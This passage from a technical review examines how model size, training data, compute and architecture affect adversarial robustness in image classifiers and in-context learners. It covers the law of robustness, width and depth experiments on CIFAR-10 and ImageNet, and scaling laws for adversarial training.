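| 50,000 (original CIFAR-10) | 154 million | 2.1 | 0.76 | 154 million |
| 500 million (with synthetic images) | 1.5 trillion | 207 | 76 | 1.5 trillion |

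Relating these values to an attack requires rescaling the images, because the theorem assumes inputs of length about 1. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7 when colour values run from 0 to 1, and a perturbation of 8/255 on every value has length 1.74, or about 0.06 after rescaling. A network that fits labels of ±1 exactly has a margin of 1 on its training images, so with a Lipschitz constant below about 16, no perturbation within the budget could change its predicted labels for those images. This rough calculation doesn't rule out either network being that smooth on the original data, so the theorem gives no reason to think WideResNet-28-10 is too small.

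With 500 million images, both values are far above 16, but this does not show that more data harms robustness, because the theorem covers only models that fit the noise in all those labels. The bound does not apply to a model that learns the general pattern without fitting the mistakes, and extra data may well help a model do that. If a classifier supplied the synthetic labels, they might also be a fixed function of the image, without the noise that the theorem assumes.

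The missing constants matter too. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) writes out every constant, which makes the bound smaller by a factor of at least 512. The largest value in the table then falls from 207 to about 0.4. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true minimum may be much higher, but no bound proved so far puts a useful limit on these networks.

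Bubeck and Sellke called their own comparisons with real data "highly speculative". For MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they used the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so Bubeck and Sellke multiplied 60,000 by an "effective dimension" between 15 and 150, which gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. Multiplying by 784 instead would give 47 million, which is far too many.

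The prediction is closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but it covers a wide range of sizes because the effective dimension may vary tenfold. Even so, the jump came at a fifth of the lowest predicted size. The starting accuracy of 10% is also what a classifier gets by always naming the same digit, so the jump may mark the size at which adversarial training began to work at all, rather than the size needed for a smooth fit.

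The ImageNet estimate is even more sensitive to the effective dimension. ImageNet has about 14 million images with about 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below that and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they suggested that existing models might simply be too small to be robust. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which gives 560 million parameters, a size already within that range. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

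### Large networks that stay steep and steep networks that are safe

Training may not find a smooth fit even when a network has enough parameters for one. A large network can represent both smooth and steep functions that fit the data equally well, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Peter cites an analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which one class of models stays sensitive to perturbations at every size, while another reaches the smoothness that the theorem allows once it has about nd parameters.

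A small network can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would do this. They cite experiments in which Rice, Wong and Kolter found early stopping effective in adversarial training.

Another problem is that the Lipschitz constant measures only the steepest place in the input space. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, objects that a function could be extremely steep in a tiny region that real inputs almost never reach, and flat everywhere else. It would have a huge Lipschitz constant but be robust in practice. Dohmatob therefore uses the root-mean-square size of the gradient over the input distribution, which a rare steep patch affects much less.

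The bound also uses ℓ2 distance and squared error, whereas most image experiments use ℓ∞ perturbations and count wrong labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) deals with classification directly. According to Peter's summary, if a classifier fits n samples and comes from a finite collection of e^p functions, with p at least n, then its average distance to the decision boundary is at most of order p/(n√d). This upper limit grows in proportion to p, whereas the earlier theorem's lower limit on the Lipschitz constant falls only as 1/√p. Because the result is still only an upper limit, a large p allows a distant boundary but does not guarantee one.

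Bubeck and Sellke described the link between their law and robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up by comparing error under attack on the training data with error under attack on new data. If an attacker may move inputs by a distance ρ, their lower bound on the gap is

$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{\text{clean training error}}+L\rho\right)^2.$$

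With the earlier noise level of 0.36, an exact fit, L = 5 and ρ = 0.06, the robust training error is at most (5 × 0.06)² = 0.09, because the smooth fit keeps predictions close to the memorised labels when the training inputs are perturbed. The robust test error is still at least 0.36, because no model can predict the noise in new labels.

More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on L itself. Across all smooth functions, the bound grows as n^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, it also depends on ρ. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which they say would enter only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Their result is a step toward a theory of robust accuracy but doesn't yet connect robust accuracy with model size.

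### Weaker assumptions about the data

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption and requires only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Its bound is η√(n/p), without the factor of √d, and it holds for any norm. For CIFAR-10 and 36 million parameters, √(n/p) is about 0.04. Under this bound, roughly one parameter per training example might be enough for a smooth fit. Wu and colleagues consider that consistent with reports that networks of about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, far fewer than the 154 million that nd would suggest.

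Fitting the data below the noise level also requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order η·n^(1/d), whatever the model's size. As n grows, points with conflicting labels in a bounded region must end up close together, and any function that fits both has to be steep between them. Once n is more than exponential in d, no function with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 can fit the data this closely, however many parameters it has.

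With CIFAR-10's full 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for the original data and 1.007 for 500 million images, so this limit is irrelevant. With an effective dimension of 10, the values would be 2.9 and 7.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that people with very large datasets might gain robustness by discarding some of the data or adding artificial dimensions. Their suggestion holds only if the model must fit the noise. Otherwise, stopping training earlier is less wasteful.

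Peter's four extensions keep the original rate of √(nd/p) and each relax one assumption. One allows inputs that concentrate less tightly around their average than isoperimetry requires. Another covers mixtures whose parts concentrate to different degrees, and replaces the constant of the worst part with an average. A third covers models with several outputs, and the last covers training examples that depend on one another, such as successive states of a Markov chain. For a model with K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K (about 3.2 for ten classes) unless the label noise is independent of the input.

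The extension to less concentrated inputs holds only for models small enough that a complexity term, equal to p times a logarithm plus a small correction, is at most 61n. For CIFAR-10, 61n is about 3 million, so the result doesn't cover either WideResNet, let alone a model with nd parameters. Peter proves that this extension needs some limit on model size, though not necessarily this one. The extension to dependent data has a stricter limit of the same kind.

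### When extra parameters hurt

None of these theorems model adversarial training. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated its effect exactly in a simple setting. The correct output is a linear function of the input, plus noise. The model is a random-features model, a two-layer network with N neurons in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the N output weights. An attacker may move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, the perturbation budget. The number of examples, the number of input dimensions and N all grow in fixed proportion.

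Without an attacker, an infinitely wide model had the lowest error, but under attack the best width was often finite. With three examples per dimension, no label noise and an attack budget of at most 0.5, the best model had more parameters than examples, but widening it further raised the error. With more data, the advantage of small models grew. In one setting, with a budget of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the error rose with N/n over the whole range. Simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions closely matched the calculated curves.

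At perturbation budgets of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model did worse at every width than a model that always outputs zero. The output of the function that generated the labels has a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation of length 1 can shift that output by 1, so even that function does no better than a constant zero at these budgets. The result is therefore limited evidence about the effect of width.

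The results don't contradict the law of robustness, which applies to models that fit the noise. Hassani and Javanmard argue that a robust model may do better not to fit some training labels, and that a smaller model can then have a small Lipschitz constant. Their calculation rules out any general theorem that more parameters always help adversarial training. It is less clear how far the calculation applies to image networks, because they train every layer and learn functions that are far from linear. However, Hassani and Javanmard also cite work in which perturbation stability often worsened with width.

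Dohmatob's results suggest that the kind of parameter added matters. In a random-features model whose width is proportional to the input dimension, memorising noisy labels requires an average gradient of order √n, and adding neurons within that range doesn't lower it. In a model that approximates a network with a trained first layer (a neural tangent model), the corresponding bound is √(n/k), which falls as the number of neurons k rises. Both bounds are proportional to how far the training error lies below the best possible test error, so they disappear for a model that doesn't fit the noise.

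### Capacity in in-context learners

In-context learning means that a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a bound for a much simplified version, in which the model has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearities and each task is a linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The prompt contains N worked examples and one new input.

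The attacker in this theory doesn't perturb the input. Instead, the attacker shifts the distribution from which the tasks come, by up to a Wasserstein distance ρ, which measures how far one has to move the tasks to turn one distribution into the other. The resulting bound on the model's error is

$$\text{worst-case error}\le\text{ordinary error}+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

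Here d is the input dimension and m, the measure of capacity, is the size of an attention head. For a fixed amount of extra error, the shift the model can tolerate grows at least as fast as √m.

The dependence on m comes from a scaling assumption. Zhang and colleagues show that the trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Neither their formula for those predictions nor their limit on how strongly the predictions respond to a change of task contains m. The factor √(d/m) enters only when they assume that the sensitivity of the error shrinks as head size grows. If models with different head sizes made identical ridge predictions, they would be equally robust. The theorem therefore shows what follows if larger heads make a model less sensitive, but doesn't explain why they would.

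In simulations with head sizes from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted square root. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With four examples per prompt, this share for the Qwen2.5-Instruct models was 0.37 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.40 at 1.5 billion, 0.60 at 3 billion and 0.57 at 7 billion.

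Figures above 0.5 are hard to interpret. The stated test range ended at 0.5, and a model that still answers correctly when most of its examples have the wrong label is very unlikely to be learning the labels from those examples. It may be relying on what it learned in earlier training. Across all 21 models, the share of flipped labels a model could tolerate correlated at 0.90 with its accuracy on unaltered prompts. Much of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore reflect that some models were better at the task.

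## Image classifiers of different width, depth and size trained by one recipe

The law of robustness allows for large networks that fit their data smoothly, but it doesn't show that adversarial training will produce them. Researchers have studied the results of training by changing the network while keeping the training method fixed.

### Early experiments with capacity

Mądry and colleagues gave an intuitive reason in 2017 to expect larger classifiers to be more robust. A robust classifier must keep every permitted perturbation of an image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the unperturbed images alone. When they made a residual network (one whose blocks each add a correction to their input) ten times wider, both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose.

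Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, later trained WideResNet-34s of different widths with the same objective, on the same data, for 100 epochs each. They attacked the networks using 20-step PGD at 8/255. At width 1, clean accuracy was 77.3% and robust accuracy was 48.0%. At width 10, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters, clean accuracy was 8.3 points higher, at 85.6%, but robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher, at 50.1%. The attack turned 41% of the wide network's correct answers into errors, compared with 38% of the narrow network's.

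In an early study of depth and robustness on ImageNet, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found that adversarially trained networks kept gaining robustness up to 638 layers. Networks trained ordinarily gain little from depth beyond 152 layers.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested larger WideResNets on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). RobustBench lists their results under AutoAttack and one further attack. With extra real images in training, robust accuracy was 62.8% for WideResNet-28-10 and 65.9% for WideResNet-70-16. With the original images alone, it was 56.8% for WideResNet-34-20 and 57.1% for WideResNet-70-16. That 0.3-point gain is very little for a network that needed a great deal of compute, though a smaller gain isn't surprising because the second pair is much closer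 in size.

### Higher accuracy, lower stability

Wu and colleagues separately measure natural accuracy and perturbation stability, which robust accuracy combines. Natural accuracy is their name for clean accuracy, and perturbation stability is the share of all images whose predicted label, right or wrong, stays the same under attack.

Their training objective has a matching structure:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)-L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\big)\Big].$$

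The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the extra loss an attacker can cause, weighted by λ. At λ = 1 the clean loss cancels, leaving the objective that Mądry and colleagues used. TRADES, a popular variant, replaces the second term with a measure of how far the predicted probabilities move under attack. Its designers recommended λ = 6 after tuning on a small network, and others reused that value for wide networks.

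The table gives results for TRADES on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. λ is 6 in the upper half and the best of six values for each width in the lower half. The last column is the attack success rate.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 35.5% |
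| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 31.4% |

With λ fixed, stability fell at each increase in width. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation, and that their higher robust accuracy comes from better natural accuracy. The last column complicates this conclusion, because the attacker made a smaller share of the correct answers wrong at width 5 than at width 1, even though stability fell by a point.

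Both can happen because stability also counts wrong answers that stay the same. At width 1 and λ = 6, the network got 23.7% of images wrong, and 21.5% of all images were both wrong and stable. PGD moves the prediction away from the correct label, so it usually leaves an already wrong answer unchanged. A more accurate network has fewer of these stable wrong answers, so its stability can drop even as its correct answers become harder to break. Stability alone therefore overstates the harm from width under TRADES. Under the objective of Mądry and colleagues, though, the share of correct answers broken rose with width.

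The 0.3-point loss in robust accuracy between widths 5 and 10 is also weak evidence, because it is smaller than the spread across runs at width 10. Wu and colleagues tested the λ = 6 networks with three other attacks, and width 10 did better than width 5 against all of them. Under FAB, for example, width 10 scored 52.7% and width 5 scored 52.1%.

Retuning λ has a clearer benefit. The best value rose from 9 at width 1 to 18 at width 10, three times the usual setting. Retuning raised the widest network's robust accuracy by about two points under PGD, but by only 0.4 to 1.4 points under the other three attacks. At the best λ for each width, stability was almost exactly 72% in all three networks, and the wider ones were simply more accurate. Even with this tuning, going from width 1 to 5 added 7.6 points, while going from 5 to 10 added only 0.8, although it roughly quadrupled the number of parameters.

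Trying six values of λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues tune λ on a very thin network and record the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness penalty at the end of training. When they train a wide network, they adjust λ continually to keep that ratio. For width 10, this method settled on λ = 16.4 and gave 56.5% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, including the tuning. The full search took 192 hours and did no better. Under AutoAttack, the resulting network scored 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES model of the same size.

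### Why theories of width disagree

Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability using the local Lipschitz constant, which here is the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget. For a fully connected network with width m and depth H, they prove that this slope is at most of order √(mH). Making the network ten times wider raises this bound by a factor of about 3.2.

The upper limit on the slope can rise without the slope itself rising. The proof also holds the first and last layers fixed and keeps the other weights close to their random starting values, unlike practical training. Wu and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from training on CIFAR-10. They recorded the largest gradient across the attack's ten steps, and it was generally larger in wider networks.

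Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, reach a more favourable conclusion about width. They also use the term "perturbation stability", but for the average change in a network's output under a small random perturbation, so a larger value is worse. For a plain ReLU network with a common choice of random starting weights, called He initialization, their bound is

$$\frac{\text{average output change}}{\varepsilon}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}},$$

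where d is the input dimension and o the number of outputs. As the width m grows, the square root at first makes the bound worse. The exponential then takes over, and the bound falls toward a constant. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a transition from an under-parameterized regime, in which width hurts, to an over-parameterized one, in which it helps.

The bound peaks at a width of H³/2, where H is the number of layers, which gives 32 neurons for four layers and almost 20,000 for 34. WideResNet-34-10 has at most 640 channels in a layer. Taken literally, the formula would put that network below the peak, where more width hurts robustness, and the two papers would agree about it. The comparison is loose because the formula leaves out constants and does not cover convolutional or residual networks.

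Greater depth worsens the bound under He initialization. LeCun initialization starts with smaller weights, which gives the bound an extra factor that halves with every two added layers, so depth appears to help. But the smaller weights also shrink the network's output from layer to layer, along with the margin, so part of this benefit may only reflect the smaller scale of the outputs.

The two analyses also measure different things. On a CIFAR-10 image, random noise typically has about 55 times less effect than an equally long perturbation along the gradient, so a network can tolerate noise well and still fail under attack. Zhu and colleagues prove their theorem for ordinary training with squared error, without an attacker. Their main result for deep networks assumes lazy training, in which the weights barely move. When they let the weights move substantially, they could analyse only two-layer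 networks early in training, where width also helped. These results weaken the case that wide networks are inherently more sensitive, but they don't show that width helps adversarial training.

Training length can reverse the apparent effect of width as well. *The Price of Robustness* reports an experiment on MNIST with eight-layer fully connected networks that had trained for different numbers of epochs. Among the narrower networks, the average distance to the decision boundary fell as width grew. When all the networks trained for seven epochs, the distance rose with width across the whole range from 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer.

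### Where to put the parameters

Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Huang and colleagues, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, in which extra depth harms robustness faster than extra width. Huang and colleagues also found that robustness depends on where the parameters are, and that removing capacity from the last group of layers could make a WideResNet more robust.

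In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used similar experiments to derive a rule for dividing a given number of FLOPs between depth and width. They also redesigned the residual block. Their largest network has about half the parameters of WideResNet-70-16. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 65.8% with extra data, almost the same as the 65.9% that Gowal and colleagues reached with WideResNet-70-16. The training methods differed, so the rule may not fully explain how the smaller network came so close.

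*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) replaced the first layer of vision transformers, which cuts an image into patches, with convolutions. This had a significant effect on robustness, and a larger one against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that the models had not trained on. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 with a 70-layer WideResNet and found that adversarial-training settings changed the overall statistics of the decision boundary more than the architecture did. If a comparison of model sizes also changes these settings, readers could easily mistake their effect for an effect of size.

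### Larger networks with more training images

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10's original 50,000 images. Later recipes add synthetic images, and with them the larger network has both resisted attack better and classified more images correctly. Three papers trained both WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 this way: *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang and colleagues, 2022). The accuracies below come from RobustBench.

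| Study | Synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10: clean / robust | WideResNet-70-16: clean / robust | Correct answers broken, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 87.3% / 60.7% | 88.5% / 64.2% | 30.5% → 27.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 87.5% / 63.4% | 88.7% / 66.1% | 27.6% → 25.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 1 million | 88.6% / 61.0% | 89.0% / 63.4% | 31.1% → 28.8% |

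In the study by Gowal and colleagues, the larger network's higher clean accuracy would by itself have added about 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The actual gain was 2.7 points, so most of it came from greater resistance to attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the same number of epochs for both network sizes in Gowal and colleagues' study, and likewise for both sizes in Pang and colleagues' study. Within each study, the two sizes therefore had the same data and training length, but not the same training compute.

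The gains also shrink as networks get larger. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-106-16, about 1.5 times as deep as the 70-layer network, and robust accuracy rose by only another 0.4 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) used one recipe to train small, medium and large versions of the XCiT transformer. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.1%, 57.3% and 57.6%, respectively. On ImageNet, the large version did worse than the medium one under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks.

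Better training and data have improved networks of a fixed size far more than extra parameters have. Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 has a robust accuracy of 44.0% on RobustBench, and a 2024 training method reached 57.1% with the same architecture and no added images. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 has reached 67.7% with 20 million synthetic images, which is higher than any of the large networks in the table reached. In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 73.7%. It is larger than WideResNet-70-16, but it was also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

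### A billion parameters on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method called AdvXL to adversarially train much larger models. Their largest was ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters. They trained it on 5.12 billion samples, about four passes through a collection of 1.3 billion web images. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The previous best model had 197 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 59.6%.

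Full adversarial training at this scale would have taken about 20 times as much compute. AdvXL avoids most of that by training first on shrunken images with one- or two-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. For the smallest model, ViT-B, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels per side in the first stage cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so a frozen text model supplied the training targets. A larger text model made almost no difference.

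The record model differed from earlier ones in size, data and training length, so we can't tell from its score alone what caused the gain. Wang and colleagues' smaller experiments help separate the effects of the three. Robust accuracy here is measured under 20-step PGD, and compute is relative to the first row.

| Model | Training images | Samples in first stage | Training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
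|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
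| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With the original 1.3 million images, moving from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points, but moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2. The attacker caused errors on about 28% of the images ViT-H had classified correctly, the same share as for ViT-B. Training ViT-L on ten times as many distinct images, with the same training length and compute, added 1.4 points. Tripling the first stage added another 2.2 points.

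With 13 million images, ViT-H beat ViT-L by 2.2 points, which suggests that the larger model had lacked data before. But the models differed in training as well as size, since ViT-H trained on smaller images in the first stage and against two attack steps instead of one.

The models in the sixth and seventh rows used similar amounts of compute, but ViT-L, trained for longer on more varied images, beat the larger ViT-H by 1.7 points. Adding parameters was therefore not the best use of that compute, at least when data was plentiful.

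At the largest sizes, Wang and colleagues trained ViT-H and ViT-g on the web images, then finished training at a higher resolution. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.8% for ViT-H and 71.0% for ViT-g, and their clean accuracy was the same. (The paper lists ViT-H at 304 million parameters, which is the usual size of ViT-L. ViT-H normally has about 632 million.) The larger model took 60% more training compute for a gain of 1.2 points. With 5,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so that gain is somewhat uncertain. Most of the 11-point improvement over the previous record must have come from data, training length and the recipe, or from their combination with size.

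The best architecture also depended on scale. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, beat the vision transformer by 1.7 points at the smaller size on the original images. At the larger size, with 400 million web images added, the transformer led by 3.7 points.

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (October 2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, slightly above the AdvXL result. They credit both synthetic data and larger models.

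### A larger network or longer training

Wu, Song and colleagues came closer to matching training compute while keeping the data and loss fixed. On CIFAR-10, they trained two vision transformers, ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) and ViT-L/2 (302 million), using TRADES and the same 50 million synthetic images. After 2,000 epochs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.3% for the smaller model and 72.2% for the larger.

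The larger model took about 3.3 times as long per training step. When Wu, Song and colleagues trained the smaller model for 6,000 epochs, three times as long as before, it reached 72.5%. This was 0.3 points above the larger model, with slightly less total training time. A difference this small could be chance on 10,000 test images, so the two uses of compute are best treated as tied. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the smaller model scored 85.9% after the longer training and the larger model scored 85.7%.

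Their best ℓ∞ result, 75.0%, came from training the larger model for 10,000 epochs, which took about 16 times as long as the smaller model's original training. They did not train the smaller model for as long, so it isn't clear how much of that result depended on size. For a defender limited to the 6,000-epoch run, the smaller model has the advantage of using much less compute per prediction.

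## Scaling laws for adversarial training on a fixed training budget

Wu, Song and colleagues found a tie between a larger transformer and a smaller one trained for longer, but that result covers only one training budget. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from model size, data or compute across a range of budgets. Researchers can use it to decide how to divide a budget before training, and to estimate the performance a much bigger budget would achieve. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, fitted such formulas to adversarially trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10.

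### A power law through 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks, one for every combination of four sizes, two loss functions, two activation functions, five numbers of attack steps, two training schedules, and training with or without a million synthetic images. The most expensive runs took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the cheapest. They divided this range into 19 bins, picked the network with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack in each, and fitted a curve to the winners:

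$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times(\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha}.$$

The fitted exponent α is 0.01 and C is 50.86. The curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the winners (R² = 0.76). Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. The published exponent has only one significant digit, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points, which is small even at the upper end. By a similar fit, the network's electricity use would rise about ninefold.

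Because this power law has no upper limit, it would pass 100% accuracy after about 10²² times as much compute. It can describe how slowly accuracy rises within the tested range, but it can't be used to predict where the rise would end.

The slope may also be too shallow. The best of the 320 networks had a robust accuracy of 60.14%. One network was trained with a published recipe for WideResNet-70-16 that had previously reached 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%, and Debenedetti and colleagues could not find out why. If only the most expensive runs fell short in this way, the real exponent would be about 0.02, and ten times the compute would add about three percentage points to a network at 60%. They also ran each configuration only once.

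The single curve also combines runs with and without synthetic images. Accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs with synthetic images, and network size mattered more in those runs. A formula for dividing a budget therefore needs separate terms for size and data.

### Parameters, images and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such a formula in 2024. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and showed the networks almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, whose Fréchet inception distance (FID) ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower values are better.

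The main formula predicts the TRADES loss on test images, which combines errors on clean images with sensitivity to attack:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to limited size and the second the loss due to limited data. E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Image quality affects the last two terms:

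$$B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Worse images raise the loss floor E′. They also lower B′, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less. E′ is 0.56 with the best generator and would be 0.48 with perfect images (FID = 0).

Training compute links N and D:

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,ND.$$

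Adversarially training WideResNet-28-10 with a ten-step attack takes about 7,880 FLOPs per parameter per image, compared with the usual 6 per parameter per token for ordinary training of language models. The figure is so much larger partly because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 292 FLOPs per parameter. Adversarial training takes as much compute per image as 27 such passes: 20 for the ten attack steps, one for a clean prediction that the attack uses, two for the loss and four for the parameter update. Each attack step counts as two passes, not three, because the attacker needs gradients for the image but not for the parameters.

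A fixed budget fixes the product ND, so a larger network has to train on fewer images. Write K for FLOPs/7822 and replace D with K/N. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At this point, making the network 1% larger would remove as much loss as the matching cut in images would add. Solving for the best N and D gives

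$$N^*=G\,K^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*=\frac{1}{G}\,K^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Because α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half. Bartoldson and colleagues report 0.48 for N and 0.52 for D, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and train on about 3.3 times as many images.

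Poor generated images shift this balance toward larger networks. The formula uses the same exponents at every quality level, so it doesn't capture the shift, but Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted individual generators separately by tracing the lowest loss at each level of compute. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, so ten times the compute would require 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the images. With one of the best generators, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43. A network learns little from additional poor images, so extra compute helps more when used for parameters, whereas with good images both uses help about equally.

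### A smaller network for the same compute

All the fits implied that the leading CIFAR-10 network of the time, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, on about 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point higher, and needs less than a third of the compute per prediction.

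The two networks used the same training compute but different data. Earlier recipes used at most 50 million synthetic images, so the smaller network probably had more distinct images to learn from as well as more training steps. Based on the published constants, the best size for a budget of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is about 90 million parameters, and the predicted gain from shrinking a 267-million-parameter network to that size is only about 0.4 points. The rest of the observed gain may come from the data or from chance.

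Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, though the rounded constants they publish give nearer 15%. The smaller network has to train on more than twice as many images, but each later prediction takes half the compute. By the same formula, a network a quarter of the best size would need about twice the training compute. One smaller than about a twentieth of the best size could never reach the same loss, because the loss due to its size alone would be too high.

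These estimates are probably optimistic for very small networks. The fit left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million good images, because some of them did worse than the formula predicted. Including them hardly changed the constants. Among the omitted networks, the one with 79 million parameters did well, but the one with 6 million fell behind on large datasets.

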